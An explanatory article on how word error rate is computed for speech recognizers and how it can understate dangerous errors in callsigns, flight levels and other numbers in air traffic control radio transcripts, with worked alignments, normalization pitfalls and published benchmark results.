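# Word error rate in speech recognition, and the errors in numbers, callsigns and flight levels that it hides

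## How word error rate is computed, and what air traffic radio speech contains

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of speech recognition accuracy. It is the number of word errors in the recognizer's output divided by the number of words the speaker said. WER gives every word the same weight, so dropping "good" from "good evening" counts as much as dropping a digit from an altitude. This simplification is acceptable for many uses, but most of an air traffic control transmission consists of names and numbers that tell a particular aircraft where to fly, and in a doctor's dictation a single wrong number can change the dose of a drug.

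Word error rate (WER) is based on edit distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. WER became the field's common measure through the recognition tests that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored from 1987. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplied test recordings and scoring software for them. NIST's *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* outlines the history of these tests.

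### The two texts and the formula

Scoring starts from two texts. The *reference transcript* is the human-checked text of what the speaker said. The *hypothesis* is the text that the recognizer produced from the same audio. Software lines the two up word by word and sorts the differences into three kinds:

- a *substitution* is a reference word that stands opposite a different word in the hypothesis;
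- a *deletion* is a reference word with nothing opposite it;
- an *insertion* is a hypothesis word with nothing opposite it in the reference.

With S, D and I as the counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N as the number of words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Most papers give the result as a percentage, which is slightly misleading because it can exceed 100. N counts only reference words, and a recognizer can produce any number of extra words. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a paper on using speech recognizers to judge software that cleans up noisy recordings, writes N as S + D + C, where C is the number of correct words. The score therefore exceeds 100 percent when insertions outnumber correct words. Suppose a pilot says only "roger", and the recognizer transcribes the static that follows as words and outputs "roger runway two seven". One word is correct, three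 are insertions, and the WER is 300 percent. "Word accuracy", which is 100 percent minus WER, would be minus 200 percent.

The reference is also written by people, and careful transcribers disagree about mumbled speech. NIST therefore lets them list alternatives in the reference files for sclite, its scoring program. If a speaker runs "what are" together, the reference can accept both "what are" and "what're", and if "the" is barely audible, it can accept either the word or nothing. Quick human transcription is much less reliable than a checked reference. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a slide on scoring a collection of recorded stories, puts the WER of the human-made closed captions at 10.3 percent.

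### Finding the alignment

WER is computed from the alignment of the two texts that gives the fewest errors. Suppose a controller says "one two zero" and the recognizer outputs "one zero". Comparing the texts position by position gives two errors, because "zero" stands where "two" should be and the third position is empty. The best alignment matches "one" and "zero" in both texts and counts one error, the dropped "two". Scoring software finds this alignment by dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of the problem first and builds the full answer from the stored results.

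Call the reference words r₁ to rₙ and the hypothesis words h₁ to hₘ. Let d(i, j) be the smallest number of errors that accounts for the difference between the first i reference words and the first j hypothesis words. When the hypothesis is empty, every reference word is a deletion, so d(i, 0) = i. When the reference is empty, every hypothesis word is an insertion, so d(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of three candidates:

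- d(i − 1, j) + 1, which treats rᵢ as a deletion;
- d(i, j − 1) + 1, which treats hⱼ as an insertion;
- d(i − 1, j − 1) + c, which pairs rᵢ with hⱼ, where c is 0 if they are the same word and 1 if they differ.

For "one two zero" against "one zero" the table has four rows and three columns:

| Reference ↓ / hypothesis → | (nothing) | one | zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
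| two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| zero | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The top row and left column come from the starting rules. In the cell for "one" against "one", the words match, so the value is the 0 diagonally above and to the left. The cell for reference "two" under hypothesis "one" takes the 0 above it and adds 1 for a deletion. In the last cell, "zero" matches "zero", so the value is the 1 diagonally above and to the left, which is the edit distance. To identify the error, the software retraces the choices from the bottom right corner and finds that "zero" matched "zero", "two" was deleted, and "one" matched "one". One error in three reference words gives a WER of 33.3 percent.

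Real scoring tools vary the error weights slightly when they align the transcripts. The DARPA test procedures, described in Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, required only that a match have zero weight, that deletions and insertions have equal weight, and that a deletion plus an insertion have more weight than one substitution. By default, sclite uses a weight of 3 for a deletion or an insertion and 4 for a substitution. Fisher and Fiscus's *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* explains that NIST chose these weights so that a wrong word would be aligned as one substitution and not as a deletion next to an insertion. After alignment, each error counts as one.

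This can make two tools report different WERs when a long stretch of words is wrong. Take the reference "wind calm runway two seven" and the hypothesis "two seven cleared to land". If every error has a weight of 1, the alignment with the lowest total is five substitutions, a WER of 100 percent. With sclite's weights, those five substitutions add up to 20, while matching "two seven" and counting three deletions and three insertions adds up to 18, so sclite reports six errors, or 120 percent.

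Even with a fixed penalty for each type of error, the best alignment may not be unique. Fisher and Fiscus give the example of "the best of times" recognized as "the test times". Either "test" replaced "best" and "of" was dropped, or "best" was dropped and "test" replaced "of". Both alignments contain two errors, so the choice doesn't affect the WER, but it matters for studying errors in particular words. Fisher and Fiscus built an alternative that pairs words by how similar they sound, and asked 13 speech scientists to choose between the two methods' alignments of 25 sentences without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the sound-based alignment in 292 of 325 choices. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) proposes another method, on the ground that conventional alignment is too imprecise for studying errors in names and specialist terms.

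The lowest-penalty alignment does not always match the errors a recognizer actually made. Pallett reports a simulation in which Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher, generated eight-word sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary with known errors and then scored them in the usual way. For a good recognizer the bias was trivial, with 2.46 percent insertions measured against a true rate of 2.54 percent. For a very poor one, the true rates were 19.0 percent of words correct, 26.9 percent deletions, and insertions equal to 100 percent of the reference, but scoring found 0.16 percent deletions and 73.2 percent insertions. The true WER was 181 percent and the measured WER about 154 percent, because the software had paired deletions with insertions and counted them as substitutions. WER therefore tends to understate the errors of bad recognizers, though the effect has nearly gone by the time a system is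 good enough to be worth deploying.

Splitting or joining words can also raise the score without any more of the speech having gone wrong. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes a recognizer that wrote "some of us" for "summer's". The standard count is three errors, one substitution and two insertions, but a listener would call it a single mistake, and the study counted it as one.

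### A full example, and normalization

Now take a controller's transmission to an Austrian Airlines flight. The reference has ten words: "good evening austrian three bravo descend flight level eight zero". The recognizer outputs "evening austrian tree bravo descend to flight level eight zero". The cheapest alignment is this:

| Reference | Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| good | – | deletion |
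| evening | evening | correct |
| austrian | austrian | correct |
| three | tree | substitution |
| bravo | bravo | correct |
| descend | descend | correct |
| – | to | insertion |
| flight | flight | correct |
| level | level | correct |
| eight | eight | correct |
| zero | zero | correct |

That is S = 1, D = 1, I = 1 and N = 10, so WER = 3/10 = 30 percent.

In one of the three errors, the recognizer got the sound right but spelled "three" as "tree". Controllers are supposed to pronounce it that way on the radio. *SERA.14040 Pronunciation of numbers*, in the rules of the air published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, gives TREE for 3, FIFE for 5 and NIN-er for 9. A rule that rewrites "tree" as "three" in both texts before scoring removes this substitution and leaves one deletion and one insertion, for a word error rate of 20 percent.

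Such rules are part of *normalization*, which rewrites the reference and the hypothesis into a common form before they are compared. Normalization usually converts text to lower case and strips punctuation. For English, the code that OpenAI released with its Whisper recognizers also expands contractions, converts British spellings to American ones and changes number words into digits. The first DARPA tests already needed such rules. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* required all text to be in upper case, "U. S. A." to be written as the single word "USA", and the date 1987 to be written as three words, "NINETEEN", "EIGHTY" and "SEVEN".

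Some of these decisions go beyond spelling. In the June 1988 tests, Pallett's rules accepted homophones, such as "two" for "to", from systems running without a grammar (a restriction on which words may follow which), on the grounds that sound alone could not distinguish them. The same substitution counted as an error for systems with a grammar, which had more information to use. Both rules are defensible, but they give different scores for the same output.

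A WER therefore has a definite meaning only together with its normalization rules. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) states that its scores are comparable with outside ones only if case, punctuation, spaces and special characters are treated identically. Numbers cause the most trouble, since "25R" and "two five right" name the same runway but count as one word and three. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) shows that a widely used normalizer can give a perfect transcript a WER of 500 percent.

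### One score for many utterances

A test set contains hundreds or thousands of utterances, and its overall WER can be computed in two ways. The *corpus* score divides the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. The *mean utterance* score averages the WERs of the individual utterances. Suppose the controller's ten-word transmission, with its three errors, is followed by a two-word "good day" that the recognizer writes as "good they". The corpus score is 4/12, or 33.3 percent, and the mean utterance score is 40 percent, the average of 30 and 50 percent. The corpus score gives longer utterances more weight, while the mean utterance score weights them all equally.

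The two figures differ whenever error rates depend on length. If w is the WER of an utterance and N its length, the corpus score minus the mean of w equals the covariance of w and N divided by the mean of N. So the mean is higher exactly when shorter utterances tend to have higher error rates. They do in the radio speech that Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, recorded at Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida. Park and Yang tested three versions of Whisper Large-v3 on 145 real transmissions: the original OpenAI release, one trained further on 673 local transmissions, and one trained further on those plus 288 synthetic ones.

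| Version of Whisper Large-v3 | Corpus WER | Mean transmission WER |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 66.84% | 72.12% |
| Trained on local recordings | 26.09% | 28.97% |
| Trained on local and synthetic recordings | 21.88% | 23.31% |

Both scores rank the models in the same order, but they differ by over five points for the unadapted model, enough to confuse a comparison between papers that report different ones. "WER" without further description usually means the corpus score. The 26.09 percent corpus score comes from 312 substitutions, 95 deletions and 70 insertions, a total of 477 errors in 1,828 reference words. The mean is useful in paired tests, which count the utterances on which one system beat another. Park and Yang used it this way and found that adding the synthetic recordings improved the score on 66 transmissions, worsened it on 23 and left it unchanged on 56.

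### Who speaks on the radio, and what they say

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft by voice radio. Each controller looks after a block of airspace, or the runways and taxiways of an airport, and talks to the pilots there in turn on a shared frequency. Controllers issue instructions and clearances, which are permissions to do something such as land or climb. Pilots make requests, report their positions and confirm what they have been told. Only one person can usefully speak at a time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the 2025 midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, cited by Park and Yang, found that blocked transmissions had kept critical instructions from getting through in full.

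Because everyone shares one channel, a message has to include the name of the aircraft it is for, known as its *callsign*. The UK CAA's *SERA.14050 Radiotelephony call signs for aircraft* allows three kinds. A private aircraft normally uses the characters of its registration. An operator's aircraft can use the operator's radio name with the last four characters of the registration. Airline flights mostly use the radio name followed by a flight identification, such as "austrian three bravo" ("bravo" stands for B in the radio alphabet). Pilots and controllers may shorten callsigns built from a registration once contact is established, so an aircraft registered GABCD can become "golf charlie delta". The airline form has no short version, so a transcript needs every character of it.

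Similar callsigns are a hazard for people as well as machines. *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, tells them to stress the digits or letters that distinguish two similar-sounding callsigns, never to abbreviate them, and to warn the pilots concerned.

Near the ground, pilots set their altimeters to the local air pressure and controllers give altitudes in feet. Higher up, they use *flight levels*. An altimeter works out height from air pressure, which changes with the weather, so two aircraft with different settings could show the same height while flying at different ones. Above a set altitude, all pilots therefore set their altimeters to a standard sea-level pressure of 1,013.25 hectopascals. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, notes that an aircraft's true height above the ground then varies along the route, but the vertical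 separation between aircraft holds because the same error applies to all of them. A flight level is the height shown at this setting, in hundreds of feet. The *flight level* entry in the glossary of ANAC, the Brazilian aviation authority, gives flight level 270 as 27,000 feet, so the "flight level eight zero" in the example is 8,000 feet.

The other recurring numbers are headings, runways and frequencies. A *heading* is the direction the aircraft's nose points, given as three digits in degrees clockwise from north, so 080 is roughly east. A *runway* takes its number from its direction in tens of degrees, so runway 27 points roughly west, and parallel runways add "left" or "right". A *frequency* is the radio channel the pilot changes to when one controller passes the flight to the next.

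Nearly all of these numbers are spoken as strings of single digits. The UK CAA's *SERA.14035 Transmission of numbers in radiotelephony* requires this for callsigns, headings, runways and wind. Frequencies work the same way, with the word "decimal" for the point, so channel 118.025 becomes "one one eight decimal zero two five", which is seven words. Flight levels follow the rule except in whole hundreds, where a controller says "flight level one hundred", though anyone may spell out the digits for clarity. Speakers don't always follow these rules. In one Daytona Beach reference transcript, a pilot or controller says "four ninety three" in a callsign, and one of Park and Yang's models wrote "four nine three". Both refer to the same aircraft, but without normalization, "nine" for "ninety" counts as a substitution.

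The long strings of digits are hard to recognize. In ordinary conversation, neighbouring words help identify an unclear one, but little in the phrase "heading one five zero" makes "five" more likely than "six". The radio channel is also poor, and the speech is fast. Park and Yang's 145 test transmissions average under four seconds each and contain 1,828 words in total, or about 200 words a minute.

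To guard against mishearing, pilots repeat the controller's instructions in a *readback*. The Austrian pilot would repeat "descend flight level eight zero, austrian three bravo", and the controller would check that against the intended instruction. The UK CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances* lists the items that a pilot must always repeat, including clearances to land on, take off from or cross a runway, altimeter settings, new channels, and instructions on level, heading and speed. The controller must listen and correct any discrepancy at once. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.14075 Exchange of communications*, a listener in doubt asks for a repeat with the standard phrase "say again". Because of readbacks, a recognizer often receives the most important values twice, in two voices and through two radios, and each version counts as a separate utterance in the WER.

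A transmission's *critical fields* are the parts whose exact value matters for safety. They make up a large share of what people say on the radio. Of the 145 Daytona Beach test transmissions, 133 contained a callsign that Park and Yang could check in full, 74 a runway, 50 a taxiway, 23 a heading and 8 a frequency. In the Austrian example, two of the ten words are a greeting and one is the verb "descend". The other seven name the aircraft and the level, and getting any one of them wrong adds ten percentage points to WER, the same as getting "good" wrong.

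## How a low word error rate can hide a wrong digit

### Equal weights and dilution

Because every word counts the same, WER can rate a dangerous transcript as better than a harmless one. Suppose a controller says "lufthansa two one four descend flight level one two zero", which is ten words. A recognizer that gets only the level wrong, writing "one one zero", makes one substitution, so its WER is 10 percent. In its transcript, the aircraft is told to descend to 11,000 feet instead of 12,000. Another recognizer writes "hansa two one four descending level one two zero". It makes two substitutions and a deletion, so its WER is 30 percent, but a reader can still tell which aircraft should descend to which level.

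Badrinath and Balakrishnan (2022), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control Communications*, point out that WER also includes errors in filler words and other words that don't matter for the task. A developer can therefore lower WER by fixing those words. When Park and Yang added synthetic recordings to their training data, WER fell by about four points, but the number of intact callsigns also fell, from 79 to 76 out of 133.

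Counting characters instead of words doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Park and Yang, a recognizer transcribes "turn left heading one five zero" without the "one". The WER is 1/6, or 16.7 percent, and the character error rate is 4/31, or 12.9 percent. Neither figure shows that the heading of 150 degrees was lost.

The same wrong digit also raises the word error rate less in a longer transmission. If the controller in the Lufthansa example starts with "good evening" and the recognizer gets both words right, the word error rate falls from 10 percent to 8.3 percent (1/12), although the aircraft still goes to the wrong level.

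Whole test sets dilute errors in the same way. Leaving insertions aside, let p be the share of words that belong to critical fields, a the error rate on those words and b the error rate on the rest. Then

WER = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a recognizer gets 4 percent of critical words, such as callsigns and levels, and 2 percent of other words wrong. Its WER is 3.4 percent on recordings where 70 percent of the words are critical and 2.6 percent on recordings where 30 percent are, although it is no better at recognizing critical words in the second set.

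WER also depends on which utterances are scored. Badrinath and Balakrishnan found higher error rates in utterances of fewer than six words. When they excluded these, along with any that contained foreign or unintelligible words, the WER of their best model fell from 22 to 17 percent. They reasoned that operational information is mainly in longer sentences, but acknowledged that short ones can matter for detecting acknowledgements and readback errors.

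### From word errors to spoiled instructions

WER doesn't show how the errors are spread over the instructions. Take 1,000 instructions of ten words each and a WER of 2 percent, which makes 200 word errors. Call an instruction *spoiled* if the transcript gets at least one of its critical fields wrong. The same 200 errors can have very different results:

| Where the 200 word errors fall | Spoiled instructions |
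|---|---|
| All on greetings and other harmless words | 0 |
| Ten in each of 20 instructions | 20 |
| Two in each of 100 instructions, at least one of them in a critical field | 100 |
| One in each of 200 instructions, always in a critical field | 200 |

The general bound follows from the fact that each word error belongs to a single instruction, so it can spoil at most one. With M instructions of L reference words on average and a corpus score of W, the number of word errors is W × L × M. The share of spoiled instructions therefore lies between

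0 and min(1, W × L)

The share of spoiled instructions can be zero only if there are enough harmless words, or enough harmless insertions, to account for all the errors. In the example, the word error rate W is 0.02 and the instruction length L is 10 words, so W × L is 0.2 and up to 20 percent of the instructions may be spoiled.

This upper limit is weak even for very good scores. In *Whisper-ATC*, van Doorn, Sun and colleagues (2024) adapted Whisper to air traffic speech and reached a WER of 1.17 percent on ATCOSIM, a set of clean recordings from simulated control sessions. The WER was 3.88 percent when they tested the model only on speakers it had not been trained on. At those rates, up to 11.7 and 38.8 percent of ten-word instructions, respectively, could be spoiled. For WER alone to guarantee that at most one ten-word instruction in 1,000 is spoiled, it would have to be no higher than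 0.01 percent, or one word error in 10,000.

The bound W × L gives no information once it exceeds 1. Park and Yang's test transmissions average 12.6 words, so this happens when WER passes about 8 percent. The WER of their model trained only on local recordings is well above that. The model transcribed 16 of the 145 transmissions perfectly and made 477 errors in the other 129. A separate count is needed to find how many of those errors were in callsigns and runways.

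### Longer fields fail more often

A callsign is right only if every word in it is right. If a recognizer gets each word wrong 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it gets a four-word callsign such as "lufthansa two one four" right is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5 percent, so more than one callsign in nine is wrong. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths and error rates, ignoring inserted words.

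| Error rate per word | Callsign correct (4 words) | Callsign and digits of the level correct (7 words) | Whole instruction correct (10 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 3% | 88.5% | 80.8% | 73.7% |
| 5% | 81.5% | 69.8% | 59.9% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because a burst of static often damages several neighbouring words, and this concentrates the errors in fewer callsigns. If the average error rate per word is 3 percent, the share of four-word callsigns with an error can be anywhere from 3 percent, when all four words always fail together, to 12 percent, when no callsign has more than one wrong word. Independent errors would give 11.5 percent.

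Badrinath and Balakrishnan's results fit this pattern. The software they used to extract callsigns and runway numbers recovered 93 percent of the callsigns and all of the runway numbers from human-made transcripts. From the output of a recognizer with a WER of 17 percent, it recovered 57 percent of the callsigns and 93 percent of the runway numbers. The callsigns usually had two to four digits after the airline word, and the runways had only one or two before "left", "right" or "center". Length is probably not the only reason for the gap, since the recordings came from a few airports and contained few different runways.

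### Wrong digits that look right

Many recognizers correct unlikely words with a *language model*, which estimates how likely each word is given the words before it. Badrinath and Balakrishnan used one that based its estimates on the three preceding words. It could correct misspellings such as "bostin" for "boston", and adding it cut the WER from 27 to 22 percent. A language model is much less able to correct a wrong digit after "flight level one", because several digits are about equally plausible there.

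The wrong value is also usually a valid one. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 pilot readbacks, some correct and some with planted errors, to test whether language models could spot the dangerous ones. In one example flight level 250 becomes 350, and in another the British Airways callsign BAW123 becomes BAW132. Neither wrong version looks odd. Changing the middle digit of flight level 120 gives nine other levels, all in whole thousands of feet. Changing one digit of "lufthansa two one four" gives 27 other flight numbers, all in the right form.

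A callsign that looks normal may belong to no aircraft in the area. Surveillance data can rule out such callsigns, but a recognizer that relies on this data may choose the wrong aircraft from those in the area. There are also many possible callsigns. In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 203 hours of radio speech that contained 922 different callsigns.

Digit errors are easier to detect in some fields than in others. A heading can't exceed 360 degrees, so a first digit from four to nine must be wrong, and a heading with only two digits has lost one. A runway number can be checked against the runways at the airport. Callsigns can't be checked this way because the number of digits varies, so "lufthansa two four" looks as complete as "lufthansa two one four".

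People make these mistakes too. *Flight Level or Altitude Confusion*, an article on aviation safety, describes pilots who expect "one zero" and so hear "flight level one zero zero" when the controller has cleared them to 110. It also describes pilots who take a request to slow to 250 knots as a clearance to descend to flight level 100.

### Normalizing numbers

Normalization can leave false number errors in the score or erase real ones. The table compares three outputs with their references, first with no rule for numbers and then with one.

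| Reference | Output | Effect on the meaning | WER with no rule | WER with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| descend flight level two five zero | descend flight level two fifty | None | 33.3% | 0%, if the rule writes every number as single digits |
| american two zero two zero | american twenty twenty | None | 80% | 0%, with the same rule |
| descend two four zero zero | descend to four zero zero | 2,400 becomes 400 | 20% | 0%, if the rule treats "to" and "two" as the same word |

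In the first two rows, the recognizer got the number right and the rule removes a false error. Badrinath and Balakrishnan report that the "twenty twenty" form is common in the United States. They also mention "oh" for "zero" and "fox" for "foxtrot", and each of these variants needs its own rule. In the last row, the rule erases a real error of 2,000 feet, but without it, "cleared two land" for "cleared to land" would count as an error that no pilot would notice. With rules like this, the upper bound on spoiled instructions no longer holds, because a transcript with no counted errors can contain a wrong altitude.

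Units can disappear in the same way. Kacprzak and Fraś show that the English normalizer released with Whisper treats "mm", the abbreviation for millimetres, as a filler word and deletes it. If a doctor dictates a measurement in millimetres and the reference writes the unit as "mm", the word error rate doesn't count it as an error when a recognizer leaves the unit out.

The rule for writing numbers also changes how much each error counts. Joining the digits turns the Lufthansa instruction into "lufthansa 214 descend flight level 120", which is six words. A wrong level then gives a word error rate of 16.7 percent, whether one digit is wrong or all three. With the digits written as separate words, one wrong digit gives 10 percent. Kacprzak and Fraś note that turning spoken numbers into numerals reduces the word count, so every remaining error weighs more.

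Joining digits can also merge separate numbers. Kacprzak and Fraś give the example of a speaker who says "One hundred, two, one, one." The normalizer converts the written-out reference into the single number 10211, but converts a recognizer's correct "100, 2, 1, 1." into "100 2 one one". Against the one-word reference, that counts as one substitution and three insertions, a word error rate of 400 percent. On the radio, "heading two seven zero one six zero knots" could become "heading 270160 knots", and one misheard digit would then make the combined heading and speed count as wrong. Van Doorn and colleagues' normalizer avoids this by splitting numbers into single digits, so that 501 becomes "5 0 1".

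Normalization can change a published score more than a better model does. On ATCO2, a set of real radio recordings, van Doorn and colleagues scored the same output of an unadapted Whisper model at 71.62 percent without normalization and 29.05 percent with it. On ATCOSIM the figures were 79.11 and 17.98 percent. Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling (2025), in *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription*, tested Whisper on German and English recordings of pilots in cockpit simulators and interviews. Their full set of normalization rules lowered the large model's WER from 68.49 to 52.00 percent, and normalizing only letter case and special characters lowered it to 52.23. Training the model on their own recordings, without normalization, lowered it only to 55.65. Formatting alone can change the score so much that a few wrong digits make little visible difference.

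Normalization can change which system scores better. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on English parliamentary speech twice, the second time with a prompt meant to make it write numbers as words. When the reference had spelled-out numbers, the prompted version had a slightly lower word error rate, at 8.38 percent compared with 8.46. After they normalized the numbers in the transcripts and the reference, the prompted version had the higher rate, at 8.36 percent compared with 7.87.

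### Flying Tiger Flight 66

In 1989 a crew made the mistake in the last row of the table, and all four people on board died. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-249F N807FT, Sunday 19 February 1989*, a Flying Tiger Line cargo flight from Singapore was approaching Kuala Lumpur when the controller told the crew to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew understood this as "to 400". The Boeing 747 went below 2,400 feet, the minimum height for that part of the approach, and hit a hillside. The most probable cause in the record is that the crew misinterpreted the descent clearance.

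Code7700's *Case Study Flying Tiger Line 66* reproduces the cockpit voice recorder transcript, which gives the disputed word as "(two/to)". The captain replied "okay four zero zero". A correction at that point could have caught the mistake. The crew also ignored warnings from the aircraft's ground proximity system.

In the accident, one person misheard another, and no speech recognizer was involved. But a recognizer could make the same mistake with little effect on its WER. The controller's whole transmission, including the approach clearance, was 15 words long, so writing "to" for "two" would give a WER of 6.7 percent, or zero under a scoring rule that accepts homophones.

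Phraseology can make numbers harder to mishear. In an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety guidance, a pilot mishears a clearance to 2,400 feet and the controller misses the wrong readback. The Authority recommends the wording "descend to altitude two thousand four hundred feet", where "altitude" separates "to" from the number. For flight levels, it has controllers leave out "to", because levels such as 220 contain the figure two.

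## The case for keeping word error rate as the main score

Speech researchers have known for more than twenty years that WER gives a wrong altitude no more weight than a wrong greeting, yet they still report it more often than any other score. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, observe that no alternative has been widely adopted. Habit explains part of this, but WER also has advantages. A score for comparing recognizers should give the same result no matter who computes it, on any kind of speech, and WER comes closer to this than the alternatives.

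### One score from two texts

WER needs only a reference transcript, the recognizer's output and a program to align them. Nobody has to mark the callsigns, decide which words matter or write software to extract instructions, which can all introduce errors. Badrinath and Balakrishnan's extraction software missed 7 percent of the callsigns even in human-made transcripts, so a perfect recognizer would lose points on a callsign score that relied on it.

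Scores that compare meaning have a similar weakness, because they depend on a trained model. Von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, point out that these scores are comparable only if the same model produced all of them, which isn't always feasible. According to Kuhn and Zimmermann, learned scores also perform poorly on material unlike their training data and don't always do better than WER.

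WER is also quick to compute and repeatable. Kuhn and Zimmermann scored 691,648 transcriptions in 52 languages with their own program and with the popular JiWER. Without normalization, both programs gave an average WER of 35.2 percent. JiWER processed about 4,600 words per millisecond.

von Neumann and colleagues add that a score for ranking systems should be "unfoolable", meaning that there is no obvious way to improve it without improving the system. WER meets this standard fairly well. Every word counts, so a developer can't neglect part of the transcript, whereas a score for callsigns alone would ignore a garbled altitude. But developers can still lower WER by fixing filler words, or by tuning a model to a public test set.

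### More errors to count

Comparing two recognizers by WER also takes less test data than comparing them by callsign errors, because recognizers make many more word errors. The standard deviation of a count of independent errors is roughly the square root of the count. Suppose an old recognizer makes E errors and a new one makes a fifth fewer. The difference is 0.2 × E, and its standard deviation is about √(1.8 × E). The difference reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when E is 180.

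On the Daytona Beach recordings, Park and Yang's locally trained model made 477 word errors and got 54 of 133 callsigns wrong. At those rates, it takes about 55 transmissions to collect 180 word errors and about 480 to collect 180 wrong callsigns. Word errors come in bursts, so the real advantage of counting them is smaller. But 129 transmissions had at least one word error, which is still more than twice the number of wrong callsigns.

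With Park and Yang's synthetic recordings, WER improved on 66 transmissions and got worse on 23. If the recordings had no real effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Three fewer callsigns came out intact, but that could easily be chance. So 145 transmissions were enough to detect the change in WER but not a change of this size in callsigns. Whether an improvement in WER carries over to callsigns needs separate evidence.

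### Public leaderboards

The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, is a prominent public comparison of speech recognizers. It ranks systems by average WER and also reports their speed. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its state on 27 March 2026, when it covered 86 systems and 12 datasets. Cohere Labs Transcribe led the main English table with a WER of 5.42 percent, ahead of Zoom Scribe v1 at 5.47 percent. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 had 7.44 percent.

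The average gives each dataset equal weight, although one of the eight in the main English table contains 100 hours of speech and another only three. It is therefore neither a corpus score nor a mean utterance score. The datasets cover meetings, audiobooks, financial calls, talks, online video and parliamentary speech, but not air traffic radio.

Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced 11 private test sets with about 30 hours of speech, to counter models tuned to the public ones. The maintainers don't publish a score for each private set, because developers could then tune to those sets too. The default average still uses only the public sets, but users can add the private ones and see how the ranking changes.

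### Air traffic results from different test sets

Wee, Wong and colleagues note in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) that most air traffic papers also use WER. Many of these papers train Whisper further on radio speech. An early example is *Applying Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Automatic Speech Recognition to Air Traffic Control* (2023), van Doorn's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, which has the same ATCOSIM results as *Whisper-ATC*. The best model had a WER of 1.17 percent on ATCOSIM, down from a previous best of 5.0 percent, and 13.46 percent on ATCO2, down from 15.4 percent. ATCO2 was recorded with simple antennas, and its test used only 113 clips, about 14 minutes of audio.

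More recent results look better or worse depending on the recordings. Wee and colleagues, who work for the Republic of Singapore Air Force, trained Whisper Small on air traffic speech with Southeast Asian accents and reached 9.82 percent on their own test set in 2025. Park and Yang's best model had 21.88 percent at Daytona Beach in 2026. These figures don't show which model is best, because the same model can score very differently on another test set:

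| Model | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Southeast Asian accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Doorn's Large v2, trained on ATCOSIM | 34.34% | 1.19% | not tested |
| Van Doorn's Large v2, trained on both public sets | 13.46% | 1.17% | not tested |
| Van Doorn's Large v3, trained on ATCO2 and tested by Wee and colleagues | 37.62% | 46.25% | 55.33% |
| Wee and colleagues' Small | 57.35% | 51.11% | 9.82% |

Noise explains part of the variation, but similarity to the training recordings explains more, because each region has its own accents, waypoints and habits of speech. Training on the same voices also helps. ATCOSIM has ten speakers, and a random split puts the same people in the training and test data. Van Doorn's higher WER of 3.88 percent comes from a test on two speakers kept out of training.

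Scoring rules also differ between studies. In Wee and colleagues' test, the unadapted Whisper Large v3 had a word error rate of 78.96 percent on ATCO2. Van Doorn measured 71.62 percent for Large v2 without normalization and 29.05 percent with it. Wee and colleagues' figure is much closer to the first, which suggests that they did little to normalize numbers. To compare two recognizers, a researcher has to run both on the same recordings and score them with the same rules.

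### Character error rate, match error rate and word information lost

People who favour WER have proposed several repairs. One is *character error rate* (CER), which uses the same formula but counts characters instead of words. Kuhn and Zimmermann describe it as the usual score for languages whose written symbols stand for whole words or parts of words, and *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) recommends it for languages that build long words from many parts. CER penalises spelling variants less than WER does, since "tree" for "three" is one missing letter out of five. But it also penalises wrong digits less. If the controller said "lufthansa 214 descend flight level 120" and the transcript has 110 instead of 120, the WER is 16.7 percent and the CER is 1/38, or 2.6 percent.

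Two other measures deal with insertions. WER has no upper limit, and it treats insertions and deletions differently. If a recognizer drops five of ten spoken words, WER is 50 percent. If the speaker says five words and the recognizer adds five more, it is 100 percent. Morris, Maier and Green (2004), in *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*, argued that WER measures the cost of correcting a transcript, which suits dictation, while most other uses need to know how much of the message got through. They proposed *match error rate* (MER) and *word information lost* (WIL). With C as the number of correct words, N as the number of reference words and M as the number of hypothesis words,

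MER = (S + D + I) / (C + S + D + I)

WIL = 1 − (C / N) × (C / M)

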